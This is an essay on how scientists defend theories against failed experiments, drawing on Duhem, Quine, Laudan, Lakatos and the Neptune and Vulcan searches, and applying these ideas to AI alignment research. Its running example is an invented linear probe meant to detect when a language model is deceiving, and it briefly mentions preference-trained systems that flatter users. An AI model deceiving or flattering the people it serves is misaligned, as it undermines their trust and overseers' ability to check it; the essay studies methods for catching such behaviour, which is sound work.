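# Progressive and ad hoc defences of failed methods in AI alignment research

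## How can a theory survive an experiment that goes against it?

When an experiment goes against a scientific theory, the theory's supporters can usually reply that something else was at fault, such as the instrument, the sample or an unchecked assumption. Philosophers of science call such a defence progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which come true, and ad hoc if it only saves the theory, though "ad hoc" has more than one technical sense. Lakatos (1968) worked out the best-known test for telling good defences from bad ones in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, using cases from physics and chemistry.

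The same kind of defence is common in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and to notice when they don't. A negative result is an experiment in which a method failed to do what its proponents expected, and a rebuttal is a reply that defends the method against that result. Someone usually has to decide whether to keep funding or relying on the method while the argument continues.

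### An invented experiment

Suppose a team wants to know when a language model is lying. Before it answers, the model turns the text it has received into long lists of numbers at each layer, and the team believes that deception changes these numbers in a recognizable way. The team trains a linear probe on 2,000 of the model's answers, half honest and half deceptive. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer and labels the answer deceptive if the sum passes a threshold. The team also trains a baseline, a simpler or standard method to compare the probe with, which in this case is a classifier that uses only the words of the answer. On 500 new answers, the probe is right 74% of the time and the baseline 75%.

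The team's central claim was that a model which is deceiving someone represents this fact internally, in a form that a simple classifier can read. The team therefore expected the probe to win. It did not, and a critic might say that the claim is now in trouble. But the result counts against the claim only if several other things were true:

- **Training.** 2,000 examples were enough for the probe to find the pattern.
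- **Layer.** The team read the layer where the model holds the information. A model with 60 layers offers 60 places to look, and the team looked in one.
- **Labels.** The "deceptive" answers really were deceptive. If the team got them by telling the model to play a liar, the model may only have been acting a part. If the team marked every false answer as deceptive, some of those answers were honest mistakes.
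- **Comparison.** Both classifiers got the same care in tuning, and the lies did not give themselves away in their wording. If they did, the baseline scored well for a reason that would vanish with a more careful liar.

Each of these is an auxiliary hypothesis: an assumption, other than the central claim, that the team needs in order to derive a prediction it can test. Write C for the central claim (the core), A₁ to A₄ for the auxiliaries, and O for the expected observation that the probe beats the baseline. The argument then runs:

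1. If C and A₁ and A₂ and A₃ and A₄, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore, not all of C, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄ are true.

Logicians call this form of inference *modus tollens*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) uses it to lay out the problem. The inference is valid, but five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the experiment rules out only the one in which all five are true. C is false in 16 of the remaining 31 and true in 15. Logic alone cannot determine which of the 31 is the actual one, or even which are likely.

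Other alignment methods are open to the same doubt. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, hoping each feature will represent something a person can recognise. If a detector built on an SAE performs worse than a baseline, SAEs may be the wrong tool, or this particular SAE may have had too few features.

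In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If judges do no better with a debate than without one, the theory may be wrong, or the debaters may only have argued badly.

To train an AI system on human preferences, developers have raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developers fit a model to those choices, then train the system to give answers that the model scores highly. If the system then flatters its users, a critic can blame the whole idea of learning from people's choices, but a defender can keep the idea and blame the instructions given to the raters.

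### What Duhem and Quine claimed

Long before machine learning, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. In one of his examples, F. E. Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in a ray of polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a beam and its own reflection should produce light and dark bands in a certain experimental arrangement. He tried it, saw no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis and accept the missing bands by measuring intensity by potential energy instead. This defence changes what the measurement means, much as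 a complaint about labels does in the probe example.

Duhem's more famous case is Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water. Newton's followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought the result refuted the projectile theory. Duhem replied that it refuted a whole system, including many assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and that physicists could have built another system on the same basic idea if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

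Duhem's answer was that scientists use "good sense" to decide when to drop a theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the theory that light consists of projectiles for years, with one correction after another, and he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not oblige him to, but Duhem thought it would have been unreasonable to hold out any longer. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a dispute claim to have it. His own record is also discouraging, since he rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity, as Gillies (1995) points out in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*.

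The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went a good deal further than Duhem, although philosophers often speak of a single "Duhem–Quine thesis". In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that experience tests science as a whole, not individual statements about the world. He concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one makes drastic enough changes elsewhere, such as pleading hallucination or even amending the laws of logic. He also concluded that no statement is safe from revision. Quine did not think all these moves equally sensible. He held that people prefer simple revisions that disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, and he called these preferences pragmatic.

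Duhem had confined his claim to physics and to groups of hypotheses of limited size. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that the claim does not imply that a determined defender can always save any hypothesis. Gillies agrees with Duhem that the group is limited. He notes that the astronomers who predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but none about bees collecting nectar to make honey. Quine later regretted stating his own version so strongly, and spoke instead of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable.

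Gillies also thinks that Duhem drew his boundary in the wrong place, since some hypotheses in physics can be refuted on their own. Kepler's first law states that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it. Newton's first law of motion, by contrast, implies nothing on its own about what anyone will observe. Alignment research contains both sorts of claim. "This probe is right 90% of the time on this set of answers" is like Kepler's law, and an afternoon's work can refute it. "Models represent their own deception in a form a simple classifier can read" is like Newton's. Disputes are nearly always about claims of the second sort, and a defender of those needs only the weaker, Duhemian thesis.

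### Being able to keep a theory is not a reason to keep it

The American philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that even if logic always leaves a way to save a theory, it doesn't follow that evidence never settles anything and the more stubborn side wins. He accepted that people are psychologically able to hold on to a belief whatever the evidence, but found this not very interesting. The claim would matter only if holding on were always *reasonable*, and in his view Quine gave no argument for that. If it were always reasonable, the flat-earth hypothesis would be as well supported as its rival.

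He then asked what it means to "reconcile" a theory with an awkward result. In the weakest sense, it means making the two logically compatible, which is always possible because the defender can delete, without replacement, whichever auxiliary assumption produced the wrong prediction. The probe's proponent can do this by withdrawing the assumption that the labels were sound. The central claim then no longer conflicts with the experiment, but it no longer predicts anything about the experiment either. The deletion also weakens the theory's earlier successes, because they usually relied on the same assumption. If the team's labels were unsound this time, and the team got its labels in the same way for the study that first made the probe look promising, then that study no longer supports the probe.

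A more demanding reconciliation would replace the faulty auxiliary assumption with a new one, so that the revised theory implies the observed result. Laudan notes that nobody has shown that a non-trivial replacement always exists. Even when one does, the revised theory may imply the result without explaining it, and may do either without being supported by it. For example, a theory built by working backwards from the data will imply the data but get no support from them.

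Laudan's reply assumes some of what he and Quine dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that, for Quine, the rules of good reasoning Laudan appeals to are themselves part of the web of belief and open to revision like everything else. This is a serious objection in a debate about the foundations of knowledge, but it has much less force in a dispute over a probe, where both sides accept the same statistics and standards of evidence and disagree only about which assumption failed. Even there, Laudan leaves open which rule of good reasoning to apply. He shows that some defences are unreasonable but gives no way to identify them.

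### Lakatos's test

Lakatos came to this problem through a quarrel between the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper held that honest scientists state in advance what result would make them give up their theory. Kuhn found that scientists usually do not do this. They work within a framework, treat its failures as puzzles, and question it only in rare periods of crisis. Lakatos thought Kuhn was right about how scientists behave. Newton's theory could not properly account for the Moon's motion when he published it, and no sensible scientist abandoned it for that reason. But Lakatos also thought Kuhn had made the move from one framework to the next look like a religious conversion, a reading Kuhn did not accept. Lakatos wanted a standard that would let scientists be stubborn but still distinguish reasonable stubbornness from unreasonable stubbornness.

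Lakatos proposed judging research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims, which members of the programme decline to give up. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the hard core, and members change these hypotheses when a prediction fails. Members also follow two sets of working rules. The *negative heuristic* forbids them to infer from a failed prediction, by *modus tollens*, that the hard core is false. The *positive heuristic* guides them on which problems to take up next and how to develop the programme's theories.

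The second of these is important but easy to overlook. On Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. He then let the sun and the planet both revolve around their common centre of gravity, because his own third law required it. Later he gave the bodies size, and then let the planets pull on one another. No conflicting observation prompted the early changes. Newton already knew that the first models were false and roughly what would replace them.

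Lakatos imagined a planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and suggests that an unknown small planet is pulling the first one off course. He calculates where the small planet must be and has a bigger telescope built to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the small planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and sends up a satellite to find it. If the satellite finds no cloud, he may question the theory behind its instruments. Lakatos did not see this as a refusal to admit defeat, as a follower of Popper might, because every step proposed something new that an instrument could look for, and any of the searches might have succeeded.

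Lakatos (1970) gives the formal definitions in *Science as Successful Prediction*. They apply to a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, in which each theory modifies the one before to accommodate an anomaly and keeps at least as much content as the unrefuted part of its predecessor. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that was unexpected or even ruled out given what people knew before. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these new predictions also turn out to be true. A series is *progressive* if it meets both conditions and *degenerating* otherwise. Finding another instance of a known fact is not progress, as when someone who already knows that swan A is white finds that swan B is white too. In the 1968 paper, Lakatos relaxed the second condition a little. Every step must still make new predictions, but these need to succeed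 only occasionally.

The definitions also explain why Lakatos insisted on judging a series of theories. To tell whether a change adds content, we have to compare the theory before the change with the theory after it. The claim "the probe works, but only on late layers" is neither progressive nor degenerating by itself, because it might be an advance on what the team believed last year or a retreat from it. Lakatos called it a category mistake to apply the word "scientific" to a single theory, though he allowed it as shorthand for a judgement about how the theory came about.

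In the probe example, two groups of proponents might write rebuttals. The first group replies that the team read the wrong layer. It proposes that deception shows up only in the last third of the layers, once the model has determined what it will output. This new theory, T₂, has the same hard core as T₁ but a new belt, and it makes predictions that T₁ did not. A probe on layer 50 should beat the baseline, but a probe on layer 10 should not. A probe trained on English lies at layer 50 should also catch lies in French, which a classifier that relies only on English words could not do. If the layer 50 probe beats the baseline but fails the French test, the series of theories is still progressive, because one of the new predictions came true.

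The second group replies only that the labels were unsound. When another team repeats the experiment with better labels and gets the same result, the group replies that 2,000 examples were too few. When a third team uses 20,000, the group blames the choice of layer. Each reply is possible, and the first may even be correct. But the group never says what to expect from the next experiment, and it offers each reply only after a result that it needs to explain away. Lakatos (1973) made the same complaint about Marxism in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*. He thought Marxists had an explanation for every failed prediction and had never successfully predicted a surprising new fact.

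Both groups make the same logical move, keeping C and rejecting an auxiliary. The test measures what each group has done with its excuse, not whether the excuse correctly explains what went wrong in the original experiment. A series can therefore be degenerating even though its excuse is true, if nobody goes on to draw a prediction from it. A false excuse can also begin a progressive series if it leads people to look somewhere useful.

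A reader can check by analysis, as soon as a rebuttal is published, whether it makes a new prediction, but finding out whether the prediction is true may take, in Lakatos's phrase, "an indefinite time". The first group's rebuttal passes the first half of the test on publication, but the second half can't be judged until someone trains the probe on layer 50.

On this account, even a long run of failures does not refute a programme. Lakatos held that scientists reject a theory only in favour of a better one, which must explain what the old one explained and make further predictions, some of which prove correct. The word-based baseline in the invented experiment works as well as the probe, which may be all a buyer cares about, but it is not a better theory in this sense because it does not explain what happens inside a model that deceives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,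 Lakatos probably did not mean the rule to hold without exception, since he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism even if there was nothing to replace it.

He was lenient in other ways too. He said in the 1973 talk that new programmes may need decades to produce a confirmed prediction, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to turn it round, so long as its record stays public. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit never requires anyone to abandon a programme.

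## What did the searches for Neptune and Vulcan have in common, and where did they differ?

Lakatos made up his straying planet, but nineteenth-century astronomers twice faced much the same situation. Uranus was off its predicted course in the 1840s, and Mercury was found to be off its own in 1859. Both times the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravity and proposed unseen matter to explain the discrepancy. Observers in Berlin found the planet he proposed for Uranus, Neptune, on their first night of looking. For Mercury, astronomers spent about fifty years looking for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist.

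### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it 17 times, beginning in 1690, and had taken it for a star, so astronomers soon had more than a century of positions. Alexis Bouvard could not fit a single orbit to both the old positions and the new, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He blamed the old observers, but Uranus soon strayed from his tables of predicted positions too. By the 1840s it was 50 to 100 arcseconds out of place (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree).

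*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the other possible explanations for the error in Uranus's predicted motion. A single comet strike could not explain an error that kept changing, and neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive unseen moon fitted the data any better. That left an undiscovered planet or a law of gravity that failed at great distances. Le Verrier would turn to the second only as a last resort. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) quotes him explaining that people had blamed gravitation for unexplained irregularities before, and closer study had always proved them wrong.

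An outer planet pulls Uranus forward while Uranus is catching up with it and holds Uranus back afterwards. The pattern of errors in Uranus's predicted position over the years therefore shows roughly in which direction the planet lies. It shows the planet's distance much less clearly, because a heavy, distant planet can pull about as hard as a lighter, nearer one. Le Verrier took his starting distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets that no theory explained. The rule put the next planet about 38 astronomical units (AU) from the Sun, where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. He then adjusted the orbit to make the remaining errors in the position of Uranus as small as possible.

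On 1 June 1846 Le Verrier published a predicted direction for the unseen planet, with an uncertainty of about 10 degrees. On 31 August he gave a full orbit and a mass, and told observers that a good telescope would show a disc 3.3 arcseconds wide and that the best time to look had just begun to pass. Few astronomers took notice. On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on the 23rd. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found an object that was not on it. By the next night it had moved. It lay 52 arcminutes from the predicted place by Laskar's figures and 59 by Krajnović's, an error of just under one degree, or less than two widths of the full Moon.

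John Couch Adams had been working on the same problem in Cambridge. A note that he supposedly left at Greenwich in October 1845 implies a position less than two degrees from the true one, though historians dispute its date. He published nothing before the discovery, and his predictions varied by some 20 degrees. James Challis, who began a search from Cambridge in July 1846, recorded Neptune twice in August without recognising it. If Challis's search had been the only one, astronomers could have learned very little from its failure, because a prediction that moves by 20 degrees is hard to refute.

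Le Verrier's success was also less complete than the sighting suggests. Both men got the direction nearly right and the orbit badly wrong:

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Time to circle the Sun (years) | 217.4 | 227.3 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

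Le Verrier had said that the planet's average distance from the Sun must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, and Neptune's was well outside that range. But his predicted orbit was a stretched ellipse that came close to Neptune's real orbit in the decades for which astronomers had good observations of Uranus, which the calculation had to fit. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce therefore went too far when he called the discovery a "happy accident". Peirce at first denied that Neptune could be disturbing Uranus. He then worked out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon Triton and found that Neptune did account for the errors, including the sighting of 1690 that both predictions had fitted worst.

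By Lakatos's definitions this was progress, because the new theory correctly predicted where to find an unknown planet, even though the assumed distance was wrong and several other predictions failed.

### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves round the Sun because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that their pull should move the perihelion by 527 arcseconds a century. Observations showed 38 arcseconds more. This excess would take about 9,500 years to reach one degree, but Le Verrier was sure it was real. Simon Newcomb's more accurate figure of 1882 was larger, and *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives it as 42.95 arcseconds.

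Le Verrier reasoned about Mercury as he had about Uranus and looked for another body, a move the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a positive heuristic. The missing mass had to lie inside Mercury's orbit and be too small to disturb Venus or the Earth noticeably. A single planet at 0.17 AU would have needed about as much mass as Mercury (Sheehan and Misch 2016, *A special centennial*). Le Verrier saw that such a planet would outshine Mercury, so people should already have noticed it during eclipses or as a dark spot crossing the Sun. In a letter of 12 September 1859 he therefore preferred a ring of small bodies, and asked astronomers to examine even the tiniest spots on the Sun. His colleague Hervé Faye suggested looking during the total eclipse of July 1860.

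Both proposals kept Newton's laws and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that astronomers knew of every body that mattered. In both cases, astronomers worked out what the missing matter must be like and asked observers to look for it. Gillies remarks that the two anomalies looked very similar, yet astronomers resolved one by changing an auxiliary and the other by changing the main theory. A reader in 1859 could not have told from the form of the arguments which anomaly would need which change. There was slightly more reason to doubt Vulcan. Nobody would have expected to notice Neptune, a faint point among thousands of stars, whereas Heinrich Schwabe had looked for a planet crossing the Sun on every clear day from 1826 to 1843 and found none. But Schwabe's failure counted mainly against a large planet, which Le Verrier had not proposed.

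In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small black spot cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier went to question him, came away convinced, and announced a planet named Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) puts its supposed distance from the Sun at 0.14 AU and its mass at about 1/17 of Mercury's. By Le Verrier's own reasoning, a planet that small could have explained only a small part of Mercury's 38-arcsecond anomaly, and the rest would have needed many more bodies like it.

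Early in 1860 Vulcan must have looked like a second Neptune, with a prediction the previous September and a reported sighting by the new year. But Emmanuel Liais, an astronomer in Brazil, said that he had been watching the Sun at the moment of Lescarbault's observation and had seen nothing unusual. Observers found no Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869. James Craig Watson, an American astronomer who had discovered many asteroids, watched the Sun when Le Verrier had predicted crossings and saw none.

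At the eclipse of 1878, Watson reported two unknown reddish objects near the Sun. Another experienced observer, Lewis Swift, also reported two, but their positions did not match Watson's. Watson had marked his positions in pencil on cardboard circles, and his rival Christian Peters argued that the likely error in these marks was large enough that Watson could have seen ordinary stars. The Lick Observatory photographed the sky around the Sun at eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908, and its astronomers then declared the search closed.

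Other astronomers tried other repairs. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed that the missing mass was in the dust that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow visible after sunset. He chose the density and tilt of the dust clouds to fit the known planetary motions. Asaph Hall had instead proposed changing the law of gravity in 1894. In Newton's law, force falls off as the square of the distance, *r*². If it falls off as *r* to the power 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about 180° × δ on each revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century, so an excess of 43 arcseconds requires δ = 0.00000016, and Hall proposed an exponent of 2.00000016. The same exponent would turn the Moon's orbit round the Earth by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown showed in 1903 was ruled out by the Moon's motion.

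Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Newton's law altogether in 1915. It gives an advance on each revolution of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the planet's average distance and *e* the eccentricity of its orbit. Einstein had no quantity left to adjust, as Hall had with δ, and the formula yields about 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury. Philosophers disagree about whether a discrepancy known since 1859 could be a novel fact for Einstein, but his theory also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers first measured at an eclipse in 1919. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, describes this as the usual pattern when one theory displaces another. Supporters of the old theory can recover the awkward result only by adjusting auxiliaries for that purpose, while the new theory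 goes on to predict a further result that observation confirms.

### When did the defence of Vulcan become degenerating?

Under a strict reading of the 1970 definition, the Vulcan defence was degenerating from the start, because none of its new predictions ever came true. But the Neptune defence would also have counted as degenerating until the planet was found on the night of 23 September 1846, so the strict reading is little help in judging a search that is still under way.

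The defenders' response to each failure is a better guide to when the defence of Vulcan became ad hoc. Until 1878 they could still name another eclipse at which to look for the planet, or another date on which it should cross the Sun. After that, the surviving versions of the hypothesis mostly made the proposed matter near the Sun smaller or more thinly spread, and the main reason for doing so was that nobody had seen it. The defence therefore probably became ad hoc in the years after 1878, and a date later than 1908 is hard to defend. Both dates come before general relativity, so astronomers could have seen that the hypothesis was doing badly without knowing the correct explanation.

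Astronomers kept Newton's theory anyway, and Lakatos thought they were right to. A research programme can be progressive as a whole even while its defence against one anomaly is degenerating.

*And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass* (2025) suggests that Vulcan escaped notice because it is a small black hole left over from the early universe. This would explain every failed search. But the black hole would also pull on the other planets, and the paper's values for Venus, Earth and Mars differ from those of general relativity by a factor of at least two. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is not definitively ruled out, which logic permits, as Duhem would have expected.

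### The neutrino and phlogiston

Missing matter sometimes takes much longer to find than Neptune did. In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, a nucleus emits an electron. Physicists expected every electron from a given kind of nucleus to carry the same energy, but the energies varied, and some energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy in single decays. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the missing energy. He called this a desperate remedy, and it looked ad hoc because he gave the particle no electric charge and very little mass, which explained why nobody had noticed it.

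But Pauli's proposal had testable consequences. If energy is conserved, no electron can leave with more energy than the nucleus has lost, and measurements over the next few years showed a sharp upper limit of this kind. In 1934 Enrico Fermi used the particle in a theory that gave the full distribution of electron energies. The same year, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos pass through matter so easily that nobody was ever likely to detect one. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected them in 1956 beside a nuclear reactor. Pauli could not have suggested this experiment in 1930 because there were no reactors then.

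Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. They thought metals also lost phlogiston when heating turned them to powder, but careful weighing showed that the powder was heavier than the metal. A few defenders replied that phlogiston has negative weight, so losing it makes a thing heavier. This reply fits the result but gives chemists almost nothing new to look for. Antoine Lavoisier thought the extra weight came from the air. In 1774 he heated tin in a sealed vessel, and the total weight did not change. When he opened the vessel, air rushed in, and the weight of this air roughly matched what the metal had gained.

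### What can an alignment rebuttal borrow from astronomy?

Le Verrier's letter to Galle is a good model for a rebuttal. In it he named a cause and a place to look, and he had already told observers when to look and what they would see. Suppose judges do no better with a debate than without one, and a defender replies that the debaters argued badly. A reply modelled on Le Verrier's would add that, after the debaters have had a stated amount of training, judges should be right at least 10 percentage points more often on a stated set of questions, and that the defender will publish the result by June whatever it is. Adams's changing predictions of Neptune's position show why the defender should not revise these numbers once the test has begun.

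Vulcan also had a proposed cause, a predicted place, and known eclipse dates when astronomers could look for it. A rebuttal with these details may well be false, but other people will be able to see when it has failed, even though its author may not agree. Le Verrier believed in Vulcan until he died in 1877. A missed date doesn't prove the rebuttal false. The neutrino was proposed in 1930 and detected in 1956, long after any deadline that seemed reasonable in 1930 would have passed. But a missed date is still a good reason to stop giving the rebuttal credit, or to spend the money elsewhere.

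Neptune is an unusual precedent for defending a failed method. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), it is still the only planet in the solar system that astronomers have found by working back from its pull on other bodies. The search also relied on a theory with a very strong record. Edmond Halley had used Newton's laws to predict when a comet would return, and in 1845 Le Verrier's own tables, built on those laws, were off by only 18 seconds in timing one stage of Mercury's passage across the Sun. After more than 150 years of results like these, astronomers had good reason to suspect a missing planet before they doubted the law of gravity. Even so, this reasoning misled Le Verrier about Mercury. No alignment agenda has a comparable record, so researchers whose method fails have much less reason to assume that the fault lies in an auxiliary assumption.

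The precision of Newton's theory also greatly helped astronomers find Neptune. They could calculate exactly where Uranus should have been, so they could use the size and timing of the errors to work out where the missing planet was. When a probe scores 74% and its baseline 75%, the gap doesn't indicate its cause in this way, so the defender has to guess the cause and then test the guess.

Alignment researchers also have less time to test a defence than astronomers did. Galle could have found Neptune a year later, but developers replace their models every few months, so a defence that takes two years to test may by then concern a system that nobody uses.

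## Why should a new prediction count for more than an explanation after the fact?

Einstein's formula gave the right figure for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers had known about it since 1859. Lakatos's test gives a theory credit for novel facts, so anyone applying it has to decide whether the discrepancy counts as novel. Another question is why novelty should earn any credit at all. A theory either fits a piece of evidence or it doesn't, and some philosophers think it is irrelevant whether the theory or the evidence came first.

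Anyone who writes a rebuttal already knows the critic's result, so their explanation of it always comes after the fact.

### Zahar's three senses of ad hoc

Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduced it to explain a particular difficulty and nobody could test it in any other way. In 1973 Elie Zahar, who was developing Lakatos's ideas, distinguished three senses of the term, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out:

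- A change to a theory is *ad hoc₁* if the new version has no new consequences compared with the old one. This is close to Popper's sense.
- It is *ad hoc₂* if no observation has confirmed any of its new predictions, whether because they failed or because nobody has tested them yet.
- It is *ad hoc₃* if it changes the auxiliary hypotheses in a way that is out of keeping with the programme's heuristic, its own guidance on how to develop its theories.

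There is nothing wrong with a defence being ad hoc₂ for a while. Le Verrier's proposal of an outer planet was ad hoc₂ until Galle found the planet. His proposal of Vulcan remained ad hoc₂ because nobody ever found it. The claim that phlogiston has negative weight was at least ad hoc₃, because it conflicted with what chemists believed about every other substance.

Three authors might rebut the invented experiment, in which the lie-detecting probe narrowly lost to the baseline. The first, as before, complains about bad labels but makes no prediction. The second, also as before, proposes that a probe on a late layer should win. The third sorts the 500 answers by topic, sees that the probe did worst on medical questions, and concludes that probes detect deception except in medicine. Suppose the probe then beats the baseline on a fresh set of non-medical answers.

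| Rebuttal | Ad hoc₁ (nothing new) | Ad hoc₂ (nothing confirmed) | Ad hoc₃ (out of keeping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Late layers | No | Yes, until a test on layer 50 succeeds | No |
| Except medicine | No | No | Yes |

The medical rebuttal passes Lakatos's test because it made a new prediction that came true. But the idea that models represent their own deception gives no reason to expect medicine to be different. If the author had a reason, for example that the developers had trained the model separately on medical questions, the same exception might be a natural development of the programme.

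### What counts as new?

Popper, and at first Lakatos, counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory was proposed. By this standard, Mercury's orbit gave general relativity no support, because it was already known. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, points out that scientists regard it as very strong support for the theory. He also imagines a theorist whose new theory implies a result that, unknown to the theorist, another scientist has already found and is about to publish. It is hard to see why this accident of timing should affect how well the result supports the theory.

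Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem the theorist was trying to solve. Later writers mostly settled on a simpler version, in which a result is *use-novel* if nobody used it to build the theory, even if everybody knew it. Zahar thought Mercury's orbit qualified, because Einstein had not built his theory to explain it. Scholars still argue over the case, as Douglas and Magnus note in *State of the field*.

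Use-novelty is hard to establish because it depends on what the theorist was thinking. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts*, illustrates this with Lavoisier's theory of burning. Historians have variously traced the theory to another chemist's article on sulphur and phosphorus, the disappearance of diamonds at high temperatures, the air that bubbles out of heated metal powders, ideas about gases, the make-up of acids, and the weight that metals gain on heating. A fact that led Lavoisier to his theory does not count in its favour, so the weight gain counts if he started from the bubbling, but not if he started from the weight gain itself. Michael Gardner suggested asking only whether the theorist knew of the fact, but this is not much easier to establish, and it would again rule out the case of Mercury.

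Alan Musgrave called a fact novel if the best existing rival theory does not predict it, so his definition does not depend on the scientist's biography. Mercury's orbit counts as novel for general relativity because Newton's theory gave the wrong figure for its precession. But if two theories imply the same fact, only the one published first gets credit.

Recent writers mostly use "prediction" to mean use-novelty. They contrast it with *accommodation*, which is fitting a theory to a result one already has. Use-novelty should be easier to establish in alignment research than in eighteenth-century chemistry, provided teams record which data they used to build and adjust a method.

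### Does a good prediction show that the predictor knows something?

In the 1840s William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising fact of a new kind cannot have done so by accident. When a theory fits the evidence, we need to explain how the theorist came to choose a theory that implies the right result. The fit itself has no cause, because what a theory implies is a matter of logic. It is therefore a mistake to argue that a theory fits either because its author made it fit or because it is true, and that prediction rules out the first explanation. The two explanations are also compatible, since an author can make a theory fit the evidence and the theory can still be true.

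*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) uses a thought experiment to address this question. A man watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin and records the results, which look random. An experimenter then asks him for the first 100 results, and he reads out the 99 and predicts that the next will be heads. In a second version, a woman predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match her predictions.

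The man and the woman proposed the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. Yet the people Maher spoke to put the chance of heads on the last toss at around 1/2 in the man's case and near 1 in the woman's.

Write *H* for the hypothesis about all 100 tosses and *E* for the 99 known results. Let *M* stand for the fact that some method produced *H*, and *O* for the fact that the method had *E* to work from. Maher's claim is then

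P(*H* | *M*, *E*, not *O*) > P(*H* | *M*, *E*, *O*).

To keep the proof simple, he assumes that a method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. The probability of guessing 99 tosses correctly is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. So even someone who initially thought that only one person in a billion can foresee coin tosses should conclude that the woman can. The man would have matched the 99 results whether or not he could foresee anything, so the match is no evidence that he can.

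Let *r* be the probability, given all this, that the method is reliable, and let *d* be the probability that a guesser's hypothesis is true once the 99 results are in. Then

P(*H*) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*.

For a fair coin, *d* is 1/2. The man's *r* is close to 0, which gives the hypothesis a probability of about 1/2, and the woman's is close to 1, which gives it a probability of nearly 1. As long as *d* is below 1, a higher *r* always makes the hypothesis more probable.

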